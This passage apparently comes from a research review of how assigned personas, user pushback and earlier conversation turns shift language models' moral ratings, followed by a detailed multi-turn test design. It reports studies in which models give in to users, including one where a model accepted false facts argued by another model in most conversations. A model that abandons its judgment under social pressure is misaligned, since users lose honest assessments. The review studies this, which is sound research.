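| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users significantly more. The correlations make the effect look larger than it is in practice. A persona one standard deviation more agreeable than another scored only about 0.07 higher on agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.01 higher in MiniCPM4 8B.

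The same nine models agreed with users less when they had a persona than when they didn't. To measure this, Shah and colleagues use what they call the trait-truthfulness gap:

TTG = (S_p − S_base) × (1 + A_p)

S_p is the persona's average agreement, S_base is the default assistant's, and A_p is the persona's agreeableness from 0 to 1. The second bracket is always positive, so a negative gap means that the persona agreed less than the default. The name overstates what the gap measures, because most opinions about ethics and politics aren't true or false in a way this test could check. In Llama 3.1 8B, 99.3% of personas had a gap below −0.1, so nearly all of them, including the agreeable ones, agreed with users less than the default assistant did. Agreeable personas therefore made this model more sycophantic only in comparison with other personas.

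Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona gives the model a position to maintain. The scoring might also contribute to the result, since a program that searches for key words could miss agreement expressed in a character's own voice.

Three of the four exceptions, Qwen 3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B, gave all the personas similar agreeableness ratings, so they may hardly have distinguished a mediator from a critic. Qwen 3 0.6B also agreed with everything, so a persona could not make a difference. The fourth exception, GPT-OSS 20B, did distinguish the personas, and its agreeable ones agreed slightly less, but its average agreement varied so little between personas that the effect is tiny in absolute terms.

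The model never gives a verdict in these prompts before it sees the user's, so the test can't separate an agreeable persona giving way from one that shared the user's opinion from the start. In Han and colleagues' test, the models answered a moral dilemma first, and an instruction to be agreeable made little difference to whether they gave in. The same persona may therefore affect a model's tendency to agree with an opinion differently from its tendency to abandon its own. The two studies also used mostly different models and different kinds of descriptions, which could explain the contrast too.

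In the simple model of a challenge, a persona can change v, the first verdict, or k, the readiness to move. The hospital administrator mainly changes v. Suppose a hospital mediator also starts at 6, but with a k of 0.75 instead of the default's 0.25. When the user argues for 2, the mediator drops to 3, while the default assistant goes from 4 to 3.5. The persona effect on the verdict therefore goes from +2 to −0.5. The mediator's larger drop is itself an effect of the persona, though someone looking only at the verdicts would conclude that the persona had vanished.

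Liu and colleagues' agreeable personas may be an example. They reached agreement more often than others and kept making emotional appeals until the end of the debate, so their changes of rating are poor evidence that the persona had faded. The disagreeable personas raise the opposite problem, because a persona told to win every argument will keep its verdict whether or not the user offers a good reason to change it. If the user reveals that the neighbour is allergic to the antibiotic, a persona that keeps its verdict is following its instructions but ignoring a morally relevant fact.

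## How earlier exchanges prime later moral judgments

A conversation can change a model's moral verdict even when nobody disputes it. A model that has just rejected ten requests, or read a long story about betrayal, may judge the next case differently than it would in a new chat. This influence is priming if the earlier text gives no reason to judge the new case differently.

Earlier exchanges could prime later moral judgments in at least four ways. A run of similar verdicts might make the next verdict more like them, or less. The model might keep its answer consistent with one it gave in a related case. A story or one-sided account might set the tone for later judgments, and an earlier topic might make one value, such as loyalty, more prominent. Any of these effects could distort a test of personas. For example, if a model given a hospital administrator persona judges a student's case strictly,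 the cause may be the persona instruction or an earlier strict answer about a nurse that is still in the conversation history.

### A run of similar verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a series of yes-or-no verdicts changes the next one. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 3B, judged whether computer code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each task had 21 test items, of which seven were clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. None was a moral dilemma, though the forum comments came fairly close.

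The models judged each item in a new conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with the answers already filled in. Those answers were 90% "no" in one version, 90% "yes" in another, and evenly divided in a third. Each combination ran ten times.

In 15.3% of cases, the model's majority answer after a history differed from its majority answer in a new conversation. The rate was 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. Noise probably explains only a small part of this, because single answers in a new conversation matched the majority 96.9% of the time.

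It is much less clear which way the verdicts moved. Temkit measures the change with a bias score:

bias score = P(r after the history) − P(r in a new conversation)

Here r is the answer "yes" if the history was mostly "yes", and "no" for the other two histories.

| Earlier answers | Average bias score | Change in the share of "yes" answers, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
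| Half "no", half "yes" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Under the formula, a score of −0.113 means that models answered "no" less often after a history of mostly "no". All three histories made "yes" more likely. Temkit nevertheless concludes that models follow the history, and that a history of "no" has a stronger effect than a history of "yes".

Other results in the same study are consistent with the formula but not with the conclusion. Temkit found that the probability of "yes" behind the code verdicts of GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B rose after both kinds of one-sided history. In the most extreme examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a rude comment in all ten trials in a new conversation and accepted it in all ten after a history of mostly "no".

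One possible explanation is contrast. The earlier answers were always accurate, so a history of mostly "no" answers contained mostly bad items, and a borderline comment may look acceptable after a series of threats and insults. Contrast can't be the whole explanation, because an evenly divided history had nearly as large an effect.

The most important factor seems to be whether the earlier turns contained any judgments. Temkit replaced 50 evenly divided evaluations with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. The average shift in the code verdicts shrank from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Conversation length alone therefore explains little of the shift in GPT-4.1 Nano and less than half of it in Llama.

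Five earlier turns had about the same effect as fifty. Temkit also reports that the position of the biased turns doesn't matter, because five "no"-heavy turns had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, came at the end or were spread throughout. But this test couldn't have shown much, because the other 45 turns were evenly divided evaluations, and in the same two models a conversation made up entirely of such turns produced a shift of about the same size.

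The effect was larger when the model was already uncertain. The average bias score was −0.135 for items on which its answers in a new conversation were most divided, and −0.041 for items on which it always gave the same answer. Models are often uncertain about open moral dilemmas, so this kind of priming could affect those judgments more than judgments about meals. This is an inference, since Temkit didn't test any such dilemmas.

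### Fixed and balanced order

In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B each judged all 21 items of an area in one conversation, so the history consisted of the model's own answers. In the fixed order, which ran from clearly good items through borderline ones to clearly bad ones, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. In a balanced order, which mixed good and bad items, Temkit detected no drift with position (p = 0.28).

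This run of rejections may come from the items themselves rather than from the model's earlier rejections. As Temkit warns, the fixed order confounds position with the difficulty of the items. The clearly bad ones begin at position 14, and a model would probably reject them in a new conversation too. Compared with new conversations, the fixed order produced no significant overall shift (an average bias score of −0.015, p = 0.31), while the balanced order did produce one, of −0.116.

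A balanced order doesn't remove the influence of earlier judgments. At best it keeps that influence steady over the conversation, which would still help a persona test because a steady influence is harder to mistake for a fading persona effect. The experiment covered only 21 positions and three small models, so it can't rule out a modest drift in the balanced order.

Another weakness of yes-or-no answers is that a history full of one word could change how readily a model writes that word without changing its judgment of the case. Huang (2026) similarly argues, in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, that the yes-no bias doesn't reflect a shift in moral judgment. Temkit tried to separate changes in word use from changes in judgment by asking "Should this code be rejected?", which reverses the meaning of "yes", but the results were inconclusive with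 21 items and two models.

Research on other tasks suggests that models imitate their own earlier replies. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models working on a task over many turns attend strongly to their previous responses and copy them as if they were examples to follow. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar persistence in three model families, where a behaviour such as making up facts tends to continue once it has started.

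Imitation and contrast would have opposite effects on a persona's verdicts. Suppose the model, as the hospital administrator, has told ten people in a row to report a colleague. If it imitates those answers, its verdicts will stay strict even after the persona instruction has lost its influence. If contrast is stronger, the next verdict will be milder, and the persona will appear to fade although the instruction is as effective as before.

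### The model's own answer to a related case

The items in Temkit's histories shared little beyond their general subject. An earlier case related to the current one might affect the model's judgment more, because the model can compare the two and judge them alike.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* compares models' answers when all the questions come in one chat with their answers when each question has its own chat. In each scenario, two patients need the same scarce treatment, and one has a habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. The models rated whether that patient was responsible for the habit, for the illness and for being denied treatment, and chose who should get the treatment. They left the choice to chance in 83% of answers in the single chat and 64% in separate chats.

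The main pattern was the same in both formats. The models held patients responsible for their habits about as much as human participants did, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5 in the kidney scenarios, but mostly did not use that to decide who was treated. Still, the rate of random choices differed by 19 points, which shows that a chat history can change how often a model gives a particular moral answer.

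Using separate chats doesn't show which part of the history is responsible, because it removed both the model's answers about the same two patients and its answers to earlier scenarios. A model that has just written that it would be unfair to deny someone a kidney for smoking might choose at random to be consistent with that answer. It might also repeat the choice it made in the previous scenario. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* doesn't treat the shared history as a flaw, since the single chat was meant to imitate a human participant, who also remembers earlier questions.

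Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, found a much larger difference between one-off and repeated choices. They adapted an experiment in which a person receives money and can spend some of it to weaken electric shocks given to someone else. In the one-off version, the model reads the situation and answers once. In the repeated versions, it decides how much to spend in each trial of a series. One repeated version also describes how the other person's hand moves when the shock arrives. The table shows how many pounds some of the 11 models kept.

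| Model | One-off choice | Repeated choices | Repeated choices with the other person's reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.00 | 13.23 | 12.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00 | 10.00 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 9.04 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 8.14 | 3.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.00 | 7.65 | 6.10 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.00 | 3.20 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 11 models | 0.36 | 7.28 | 4.86 |

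Nine of the 11 models kept more money when they made repeated choices than when they made a single one. The wording of the question also changed, so the difference may not mean that each selfish choice made the next one easier. The one-off question is "What would you choose to do?", which invites a general commitment to prevent harm, while the question in the repeated versions is how much the model chooses to spend on this trial, which invites an intermediate amount.

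Qwen2.5-14B kept £10.00 in every run of the repeated version without reactions. That looks more like a fixed rule for each trial than a gradual response to its own earlier choices. To measure the influence of those choices, Zhang and colleagues would have to ask the same per-trial question without the history.

The reactions differ because a description of someone in pain is morally relevant. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B and DeepSeek-V3 all kept significantly less money in a series with the reactions than in a similar series without them. At least part of that change is a justified response to new information, so it shouldn't count as priming.

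The same problem arises when the case itself develops. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) used 3,302 dilemmas that become more serious over five steps. In one example, a person who badly needs money finds a wallet and has to decide whether to return it. A stranger then claims the wallet but doesn't seem familiar with it, and finally pulls out a knife. At each step, the model receives the earlier steps and its own earlier choices.

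Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used three models, including two of the nine, to label each option with the value it expressed. They then scored how often each tested model chose a value when it was available, from −0.5 (never) to +0.5 (always). Between the first and last steps, Gemini's preference for fairness rose from +0.026 to +0.182, and Claude's preference for purity fell from +0.02 to −0.083. All nine models consistently favoured care, with scores between +0.13 and +0.24.

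None of these changes is clearly a fault. Someone who would keep the wallet from a doubtful stranger can reasonably hand it over at knifepoint. Wu and colleagues argue that the models follow cues in the context instead of stable principles, partly because their preferences between values seem inconsistent. But DeepSeek-V3's preferences fit a single ranking of care first, then purity, then fairness. It favored care over purity 59% of the time, purity over fairness 57% of the time, and care over fairness only 52% of the time.

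A better test of priming is to give the model the last step without its earlier choices. Wu and colleagues compared the full sequence with isolated steps, and they describe the isolated answers as focused on care and less coherent from one step to the next. They give no figures for this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the model's earlier choices.

### Stories and one-sided accounts

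A story can influence a model's moral judgments even if the story contains none of the model's own verdicts. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had ten models read negative stories before answering moral questions from a standard test. Of the 300 stories, 100 were about killings and were adapted from real criminal cases, and 200 were about everyday wrongs such as deception, privacy violations and mistreatment of vulnerable people.

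After the stories about killings, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 49.2%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. Llama-3.3-Nemotron 49B's accuracy hardly changed. The everyday stories often lowered accuracy too, though a few models did slightly better after some of them.

According to Yu and colleagues, as the models' accuracy fell, GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more tolerant of wrongdoing, while Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 became too strict and condemned harmless behaviour.

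The experiment compared a story with no story, so some of the drop might come from placing a long, irrelevant text before the question, whatever its moral content. Ding and colleagues controlled for this in their study of programming sessions by giving the model meaningless filler of the same length. A cheerful story of equal length would be another useful control.

Two of the results suggest that content matters. Accuracy on questions about vulnerable people fell more after stories about vulnerable people than after stories about killings. First-person stories also had a stronger effect than third-person stories about the same events, by up to 18% in some conditions. The second result is especially relevant to personas, because a model playing a character also fills the conversation history with first-person text.

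There is also evidence that models can resist a story. Chun and Elkins (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on 162 scenarios that combined a decision with a persuasive narrative. The models were sensitive to the format of the question, but their decisions changed little when the narrative gave an emotional reason to decide differently. Chun and Elkins describe this as separating adherence to a rule from the story around it. In an open dilemma, the model has no such rule to apply, so stories might have more influence there.

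Unlike a story about strangers, a one-sided account of the case under judgment contains claims about what happened in that case, so there is some reason for a model given only one side to favour it. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, retelling a quarrel from another point of view changed many of the verdicts, and they worry that a model's verdict may depend on how skilfully someone presents a case. A fair test using the nurse's case would give the model both sides before asking for a verdict. It would be harder to justify a verdict that still favoured the side presented first or at greater length.

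### Values that an earlier topic makes prominent

Suppose a user spends ten turns discussing great friendships in literature and then describes the nurse's case. Those turns were about loyalty, but they included no reason for or against reporting a colleague. If the model now gives loyalty more weight than it would have without them, the earlier topic has primed its verdict.

None of the experiments described here isolates this effect. The closest evidence is that stories about vulnerable people had a stronger influence on questions about vulnerable people. But those stories were also negative and described specific wrongs, so their influence may have come from their tone or the behaviour they depicted. A discussion that only mentions a value might have much less influence. Temkit's factual questions had little effect on GPT-4.1 Nano, but their topics were unrelated to the code it was judging.

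If an experiment found an effect of topic, the effect might not be priming. A user who keeps returning to loyalty may be revealing what matters to them, and it may be appropriate for a model to consider this when advising them. OpenAI's example of a person who wants predictable working hours is similar. An effect would be better evidence of priming if the topic came from someone else's text, such as an article the user asked the model to proofread, because the topic would reveal less about the user's priorities.

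### Order effects in people

Human moral judgments also depend on what came before. In trolley problems, people who first consider pushing a man to his death to save five others typically judge flipping a switch more harshly than people who consider the switch first.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral scenarios affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. The scenarios concerned intended versus merely foreseen harm, acting versus failing to act, and the role of luck. Their order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

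In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case. This didn't reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

An order effect shows that something other than the merits of the case influenced the verdict. It doesn't show that a model lacks moral knowledge, since experts in moral philosophy have order effects too. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the two options within a question changed the pattern of moral priorities in 26 of 30 sets of questions across five models. This differs from the order effect in the trolley studies, where the earlier case affects the verdict on the later one.

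Order effects may also have different causes in people and models. A person who has condemned pushing the man may remember that judgment and feel obliged to apply the same principle to the switch. A model receives its earlier answer as text, which researchers can delete or rewrite. They can also run the same model on both orders in separate conversations, whereas a person who has judged the cases in one order can't judge them afresh in the other.

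Zhang and colleagues compared their models with human participants directly, but the comparison is weak. Both people and models kept more money over repeated choices than in a one-off choice. Across the repeated versions, people kept more as the consequences became more concrete, whereas the models kept the least when they read the other person's reactions. The human figures come from the original laboratory experiment with real shocks. Zhang and colleagues describe that experiment in their introduction as finding the opposite, so the contrast needs checking against the original data. Temkit had no human comparison.

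Order effects could be desirable in a persona meant to predict how people answer a survey. If participants judge the second case more harshly after the first, an accurate simulation should do the same. This justification doesn't apply to a persona that gives moral advice.

### After a persona is withdrawn

A developer may remove a persona partway through a conversation, or a user may ask the model to stop playing the character. The instruction then no longer applies, but the character's replies remain in the history and may prime the model's next moral judgment.

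None of these studies tests moral judgments after a persona has been assigned and then withdrawn. In the closest test, Fraile Navarro's, the conversation history alone kept the agent Paul in character after his persona instruction disappeared. But that test measured the agent's sense of its own identity, which may not predict its judgment of the nurse.

The trace of a withdrawn persona can be written as a subtraction:

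trace = average verdict after the persona is withdrawn − average verdict after the same user messages without any persona

Suppose a model with the hospital administrator persona gives the nurse's case a 6, the developer deletes the persona instruction, and the model then gives the student's case a 3.5. If a model that never had the persona gives the student's case a 3 after the same user messages, the trace is the difference, +0.5.

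It is hard to predict how large the trace would be. The administrator's run of strict verdicts might make the model's next verdict stricter, or more lenient by contrast. The model might also keep its verdict consistent with its answer about the nurse, which is a related case. But in Wang and Koch's tests, a planted "previous answer" mostly had little effect on newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a bare number in the history may leave little trace. The administrator's explanations could leave a larger one, because a paragraph about why rules exist contains an argument the model can apply to the student.

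How the persona ends probably affects later judgments too. If the developer deletes the persona instruction, the strict replies remain in the conversation with no explanation, and the model may treat them as its own views. If the user says "stop playing the administrator", the model can attribute those replies to a character and disregard them, although the original instruction may still be in the system prompt and conflict with the user's request.

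The persona's effect is certain to disappear in one case, when the developer removes the instruction and also replaces the administrator's replies with the ones the default assistant would have given. The model then receives the same input as if the persona had never existed, so any remaining difference is noise.

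## Designing a multi-turn test

The proposed test varies persona, challenge and priming together on moral questions. Most of its parts come from existing studies.

Every conversation follows the same plan:

1. The system prompt contains a persona or leaves it out.
2. The user describes a moral case, such as the nurse's, and the model rates it from 1 to 7.
3. The middle of the conversation follows, with either 20 turns or none.
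4. The user raises one more matter, the preceding exchange.
5. The tester copies the conversation. In one copy, the model rates the first case again. In another, it rates a new case, such as the student's.

Both final ratings are necessary. If the user has revealed a new fact about the nurse's colleague, the rating of the nurse's case should change, but the rating of the student's case shouldn't. If both change by the same amount, the model has probably become stricter or more lenient in general.

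### Personas, middles and preceding exchanges

The test has four persona conditions: no persona (the default assistant), two opposed moral personas and one morally neutral persona. For the nurse's case, one moral persona could be a hospital administrator who believes that rules exist for a reason, and the other an administrator who believes that colleagues must be able to trust each other. The neutral persona could be an administrator who collects railway maps. If the map collector's ratings differ from the default assistant's as much as the strict administrator's do, the effect comes from the job or from playing any character, not from the moral outlook.

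The wording of a persona could also matter. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used pairs of opposed instructions, such as one for a rude character and one for a respectful character, and asked the same questions under each. They used five wordings of each pair to develop their method and five others for the final test. The proposed test would likewise use several wordings of each persona and keep some out of the pilot.

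The middle of the conversation has five versions: nothing, neutral talk, bare disagreement, a weak reason and a relevant new fact. The neutral talk is 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe. In the last three versions, a message about the nurse replaces the first request, and the other 19 stay the same. The user might write only that the nurse should keep quiet, or add that the colleague has always been friendly to her (a weak reason), or reveal that the hospital lets staff take leftover medicine home (a relevant fact).

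Twenty turns is a compromise between cost and the risk of stopping too early. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) measured how a history of earlier rounds changed models' favouritism towards their own group. The effect levelled off after five rounds in GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, but was still growing at 10 to 20 rounds in GPT-4.1 and o3.

The preceding exchange is an unrelated question, a case that clearly favours following a rule, or a case that clearly favours loyalty. It comes directly before the final question because 20 recipes in between might erase its influence. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, behaviours such as refusing a request carried over less from one answer to the next when the questions were on unrelated topics.

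The two value cases should be equally serious, because people often judge a bad deed less harshly after hearing about a worse one. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) lists this effect among the reasons why testing dilemmas in isolation has limits. In the rule case, a friend could ask the nurse to sign for a safety check he skipped. In the loyalty case, a curious acquaintance could ask her to repeat what a friend told her in confidence. A pilot should confirm that the model refuses both requests under every persona.

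### From 108 cells to 35

The test needs nine middles instead of five. Each of the three challenges needs two versions, one for reporting and one against, because only one of them pushes the strict administrator the same way as a fading persona would. The test also needs a control in which the user asks for a second look without disagreeing. With four personas and three preceding exchanges, that makes 4 × 9 × 3 = 108 combinations, or cells. Running 40 dilemmas ten times each in every cell would take 43,200 conversations per model. Tennant and colleagues, whose crossed design is the main precedent, had 12,000 per model and ran each one once.

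Most of the 108 cells aren't needed for the main comparisons. The table shows how many to keep.

| Persona | No middle | Neutral talk | Second look | Three challenges, two directions each | Neutral talk, then a value case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Strict administrator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Loyal administrator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Map collector | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

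The preceding exchange is the unrelated question in every column except the one for value cases. These 35 cells need 14,000 conversations per model. They still show whether the persona effect fades during neutral talk and whether a challenge or a value case changes it.

The smaller design can't show whether priming alters how a persona responds to a challenge. To find out, the tester could add the bare disagreement, in both directions, before each of the two value cases. Doing this with no persona and with the two moral personas adds 12 cells, which could run on a subset of the dilemmas. The tester should choose the subset before seeing any results. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) chose ten conversations in advance for each combination of model and task in their most resource-intensive control.

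The experimenter should choose the direction of each challenge at random, regardless of the model's rating. If the user always disputed the rating, the strict administrator would mostly hear arguments against reporting and the loyal administrator arguments for it, so the personas would have different conversations. With random directions, the user sometimes agrees with the model. Those runs are useful too, and Wang and Koch included supporting arguments as a control, as well as trials that reminded the model of its previous answer without any argument.

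### Length, order and wording

A long history could change a verdict through its content or its length. To separate the two, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In another version, they repeated the word until it matched the length of the original reply. Final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, so a shorter history didn't explain the improvement. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on practical tasks such as mathematics and programming.

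All the filled middles should have about the same number of tokens. The user's messages are easy to match, but a talkative persona may write twice as much as the default assistant. The tester could use the system prompt to request replies of about 80 words from every version, and should still report the actual lengths. A small extra group with meaningless filler, as in Ding and colleagues' study of programming sessions, would show whether the recipes themselves have an effect.

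The second look is a message, such as "Please read the case again and give your rating," that replaces the challenge and is about as long as the bare disagreement. If ratings change more after a bare disagreement than after a second look, the extra change is a response to the user's opinion and not to the repeated question. Rabby and colleagues' study of moral sycophancy lacked this control.

To balance order, half of the conversations put the nurse's case first and the student's last, and the other half swap them. The meanings of 1 and 7 also swap, so that a general preference for high numbers isn't mistaken for strictness. Each run shuffles the ordinary requests.

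Each dilemma should have at least three wordings with the same moral content. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, four rewordings changed the size of the history effect, especially in smaller models, but did not change its direction in the stronger models. A test with a single wording might therefore correctly show that a persona's effect fades but mismeasure how much.

The arguments also need several versions. Wang and Koch generated their arguments five times for 20 dilemmas and repeated the analysis on four models. The effect of distance had the same direction in 19 of the 20 repetitions.

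### Exchanging the histories

By turn 22, a model with a persona differs from the default assistant in its system prompt and in its history, which contains replies it generated with the persona. To separate the effects of the prompt and the history, the tester can give the persona's history to the model without a persona, and the default assistant's history to the model with one. The user's messages are the same in both histories, so only the replies differ.

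The table shows invented ratings of the student's case after neutral talk.

| Instruction at the final question | History written without a persona | History written by the strict administrator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.5 |
| Strict administrator | 3.5 | 4 |

The ordinary comparison is between the 3 and the 4. The exchange shows that half a point of this difference comes from the instruction and half a point from the earlier replies. If the ratings were 3 and 4 in both rows, the instruction would no longer have any effect, and the persona would affect the ratings only through the earlier replies. The ordinary comparison would give 3 and 4 in either case, so it can't distinguish between them. The exchange can reuse the existing conversations and requires only new final questions.

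Fraile Navarro's experiments with the agent Paul are the closest precedent, although they didn't measure moral verdicts. In one follow-up, he removed the persona instruction but kept the conversation history, then restored the instruction. The model went back to speaking as Paul in all five sessions.

His study also shows why testers should record exactly what the model receives. The faulty software sent a system prompt of 44,654 characters with the first request and only 27,478 with the second, although nothing in the visible conversation had changed. The wording of the final question also matters. When the user no longer addressed the agent as Paul, none of ten sessions showed open confusion, but all ten agents identified as Claude when asked directly. The final question shouldn't mention the role, because a moral question that begins "As an administrator, what do you think?" would reintroduce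 the persona.

*New Model, Old Habits*, a 2026 study of agents that switch models between sessions, compares passing on a history unchanged, without the earlier model's hidden reasoning, and as a summary. In the moral test, the main exchange should leave out hidden reasoning from both histories, because it might contain a sentence like "I'm a strict administrator, so I should report this," which would pass on the persona instruction along with the history.

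A third kind of history could be a summary that keeps the administrator's verdicts but drops the character's voice. If the summary shifts the default assistant's judgments as much as the full history does, then the influence comes from the verdicts rather than the style.

The tester can also replace all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged". This might confuse the model, but *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations, models often performed about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. To find out which replies matter most, the tester could replace one at a time and let the model write the later ones again. When Li and colleagues did this in 237 conversations that had gone badly, more than half of the replacements left the final result unchanged, so a history's influence may come from a few replies.

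### Asking for verdicts in copies

If the model rates the nurse's case after every turn, its earlier ratings stay in the conversation history, and a row of 6s may keep the next rating at 6. Kumaran and colleagues found that models kept their earlier answer more often when they could see it. Asking for a rating every turn also makes the conversation look like an experiment.

The tester therefore asks each question in a separate copy of the conversation, as in the dialogue conditioning of Luz de Araujo and colleagues. The tester makes these copies after the first rating, the first message of the middle of the conversation, 5, 10 and 20 turns of the middle, and the preceding exchange. The copy right after a challenge shows the immediate response, and later copies show whether it lasts. Each of the ten runs should generate its own conversation so that an odd turn affects only one run.

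The first rating has to stay in the main conversation because the user may dispute it. In a small extra group of conversations, the model could discuss the nurse's case without giving a rating, which would show how much the first rating influences the rest of the conversation.

Copies also leave out any commitment the model develops by giving its opinion repeatedly, as a real user may ask it to do. In another small group, the model should therefore give its rating in the main conversation after every turn. The difference between these ratings and those from the copies is the effect of repeated asking.

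In some copies, the user should ask for advice in ordinary language, because a demand for a number may make the model revert to its default assistant persona. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) scores free-text answers with a judge model, which sorts each decision into one of two sides or "no clear commitment" and records refusals separately. The researchers checked the judge by swapping the order of the options, using neutral labels, repeating the judgments and adding a judge from another model family. A person also coded difficult cases without seeing the judge's labels.

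### Scripted and simulated users

In the main test, the user's messages come from a script, as they do in Tennant and colleagues' study. Every persona therefore receives the same words in the same order, which is necessary for the exchange of histories. But a script can't respond to what the model says, so if the model asks a question, the user's next message won't answer it. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises tests with prewritten messages as unnatural and shallow, and concludes that language models can be an effective, cheap substitute for human users.

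A simulated user can press a point that the model has half conceded, so it probably better shows how a model holds up against a determined person. But the result depends on the simulator. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 argue for false facts, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in within 25 turns in 92% of conversations. The rate fell to 75% when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user, and to 81% when Claude Sonnet 5 was limited to four tactics.

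The choice of simulator affects results on practical tasks too. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), GPT-4o handled retail customers, and its success rate differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) cites studies in which changing the simulator altered the ranking of the tested models.

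Simulated users also differ from people in consistent ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 human participants and found that the simulated users were too cooperative, too similar in style and rarely frustrated. A simulator instructed never to concede, like the one in *SPINE*, avoids the excessive cooperation but may be more stubborn than most people.

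A user simulator may reply more sharply to a stern administrator persona than to the default assistant, so the two would face different arguments. Real users might react to sternness in the same way, but a tester who wants to know whether the persona makes the verdict firmer has to remove this difference.

One solution is a second, smaller test with simulated users based on models from two companies. The tester records every message that a simulator writes to the administrator and replays them to the default assistant, then does the same with messages written to the default assistant, replaying them to the administrator. If the administrator holds its position better than the default assistant only against messages written for it, its manner has influenced the simulated user. If it also does so against messages written for the default assistant, the persona itself makes the verdict firmer.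 Some replayed messages will fit the new conversation badly, so this works best with short objections.

### Choosing the dilemmas

In a suitable dilemma, ratings can move in either direction. The default assistant should rate it near the middle, and the two moral personas should rate it on opposite sides without reaching 1 or 7. The tester can select such cases in a pilot and then measure the first-turn effect again in fresh runs.

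Repeating a case in the pilot doesn't reveal every kind of instability. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that for 37.9% of their dilemmas, the verdict was stable after small edits but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. The three wordings of a case should therefore have the same narrator.

The test should also include a few cases with an obvious answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses the MoralChoice collection, which has 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios. If discussing 20 recipes changes the model's verdict on a clear case, the model may have misread the scale or lost track of the conversation, and a similar change on an open dilemma would then be weak evidence about the persona.

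Before any model runs, a group of people should read each challenge and judge whether it gives a morally relevant reason, how strong the reason is and which verdict it supports. If they did this afterwards, the tester might call a reason weak because it didn't change the models' ratings. The tester can also use these judgments to balance the strength of the arguments for and against reporting.

Published dilemmas are useful because human answers to them often exist, but they may also be in the models' training data. The 20 dilemmas in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* are established, and 19 keep their original wording. Tennant and colleagues argue that this contamination matters less when researchers compare a model's verdicts with each other than when they mark them as right or wrong. They are right about accuracy, but a memorised verdict might also be harder to change, which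 would make a persona's effect look weaker and the default assistant's verdicts look more stable. Most of the 40 dilemmas should therefore be new, with a few well-known ones for comparison.

### Models that suspect a test

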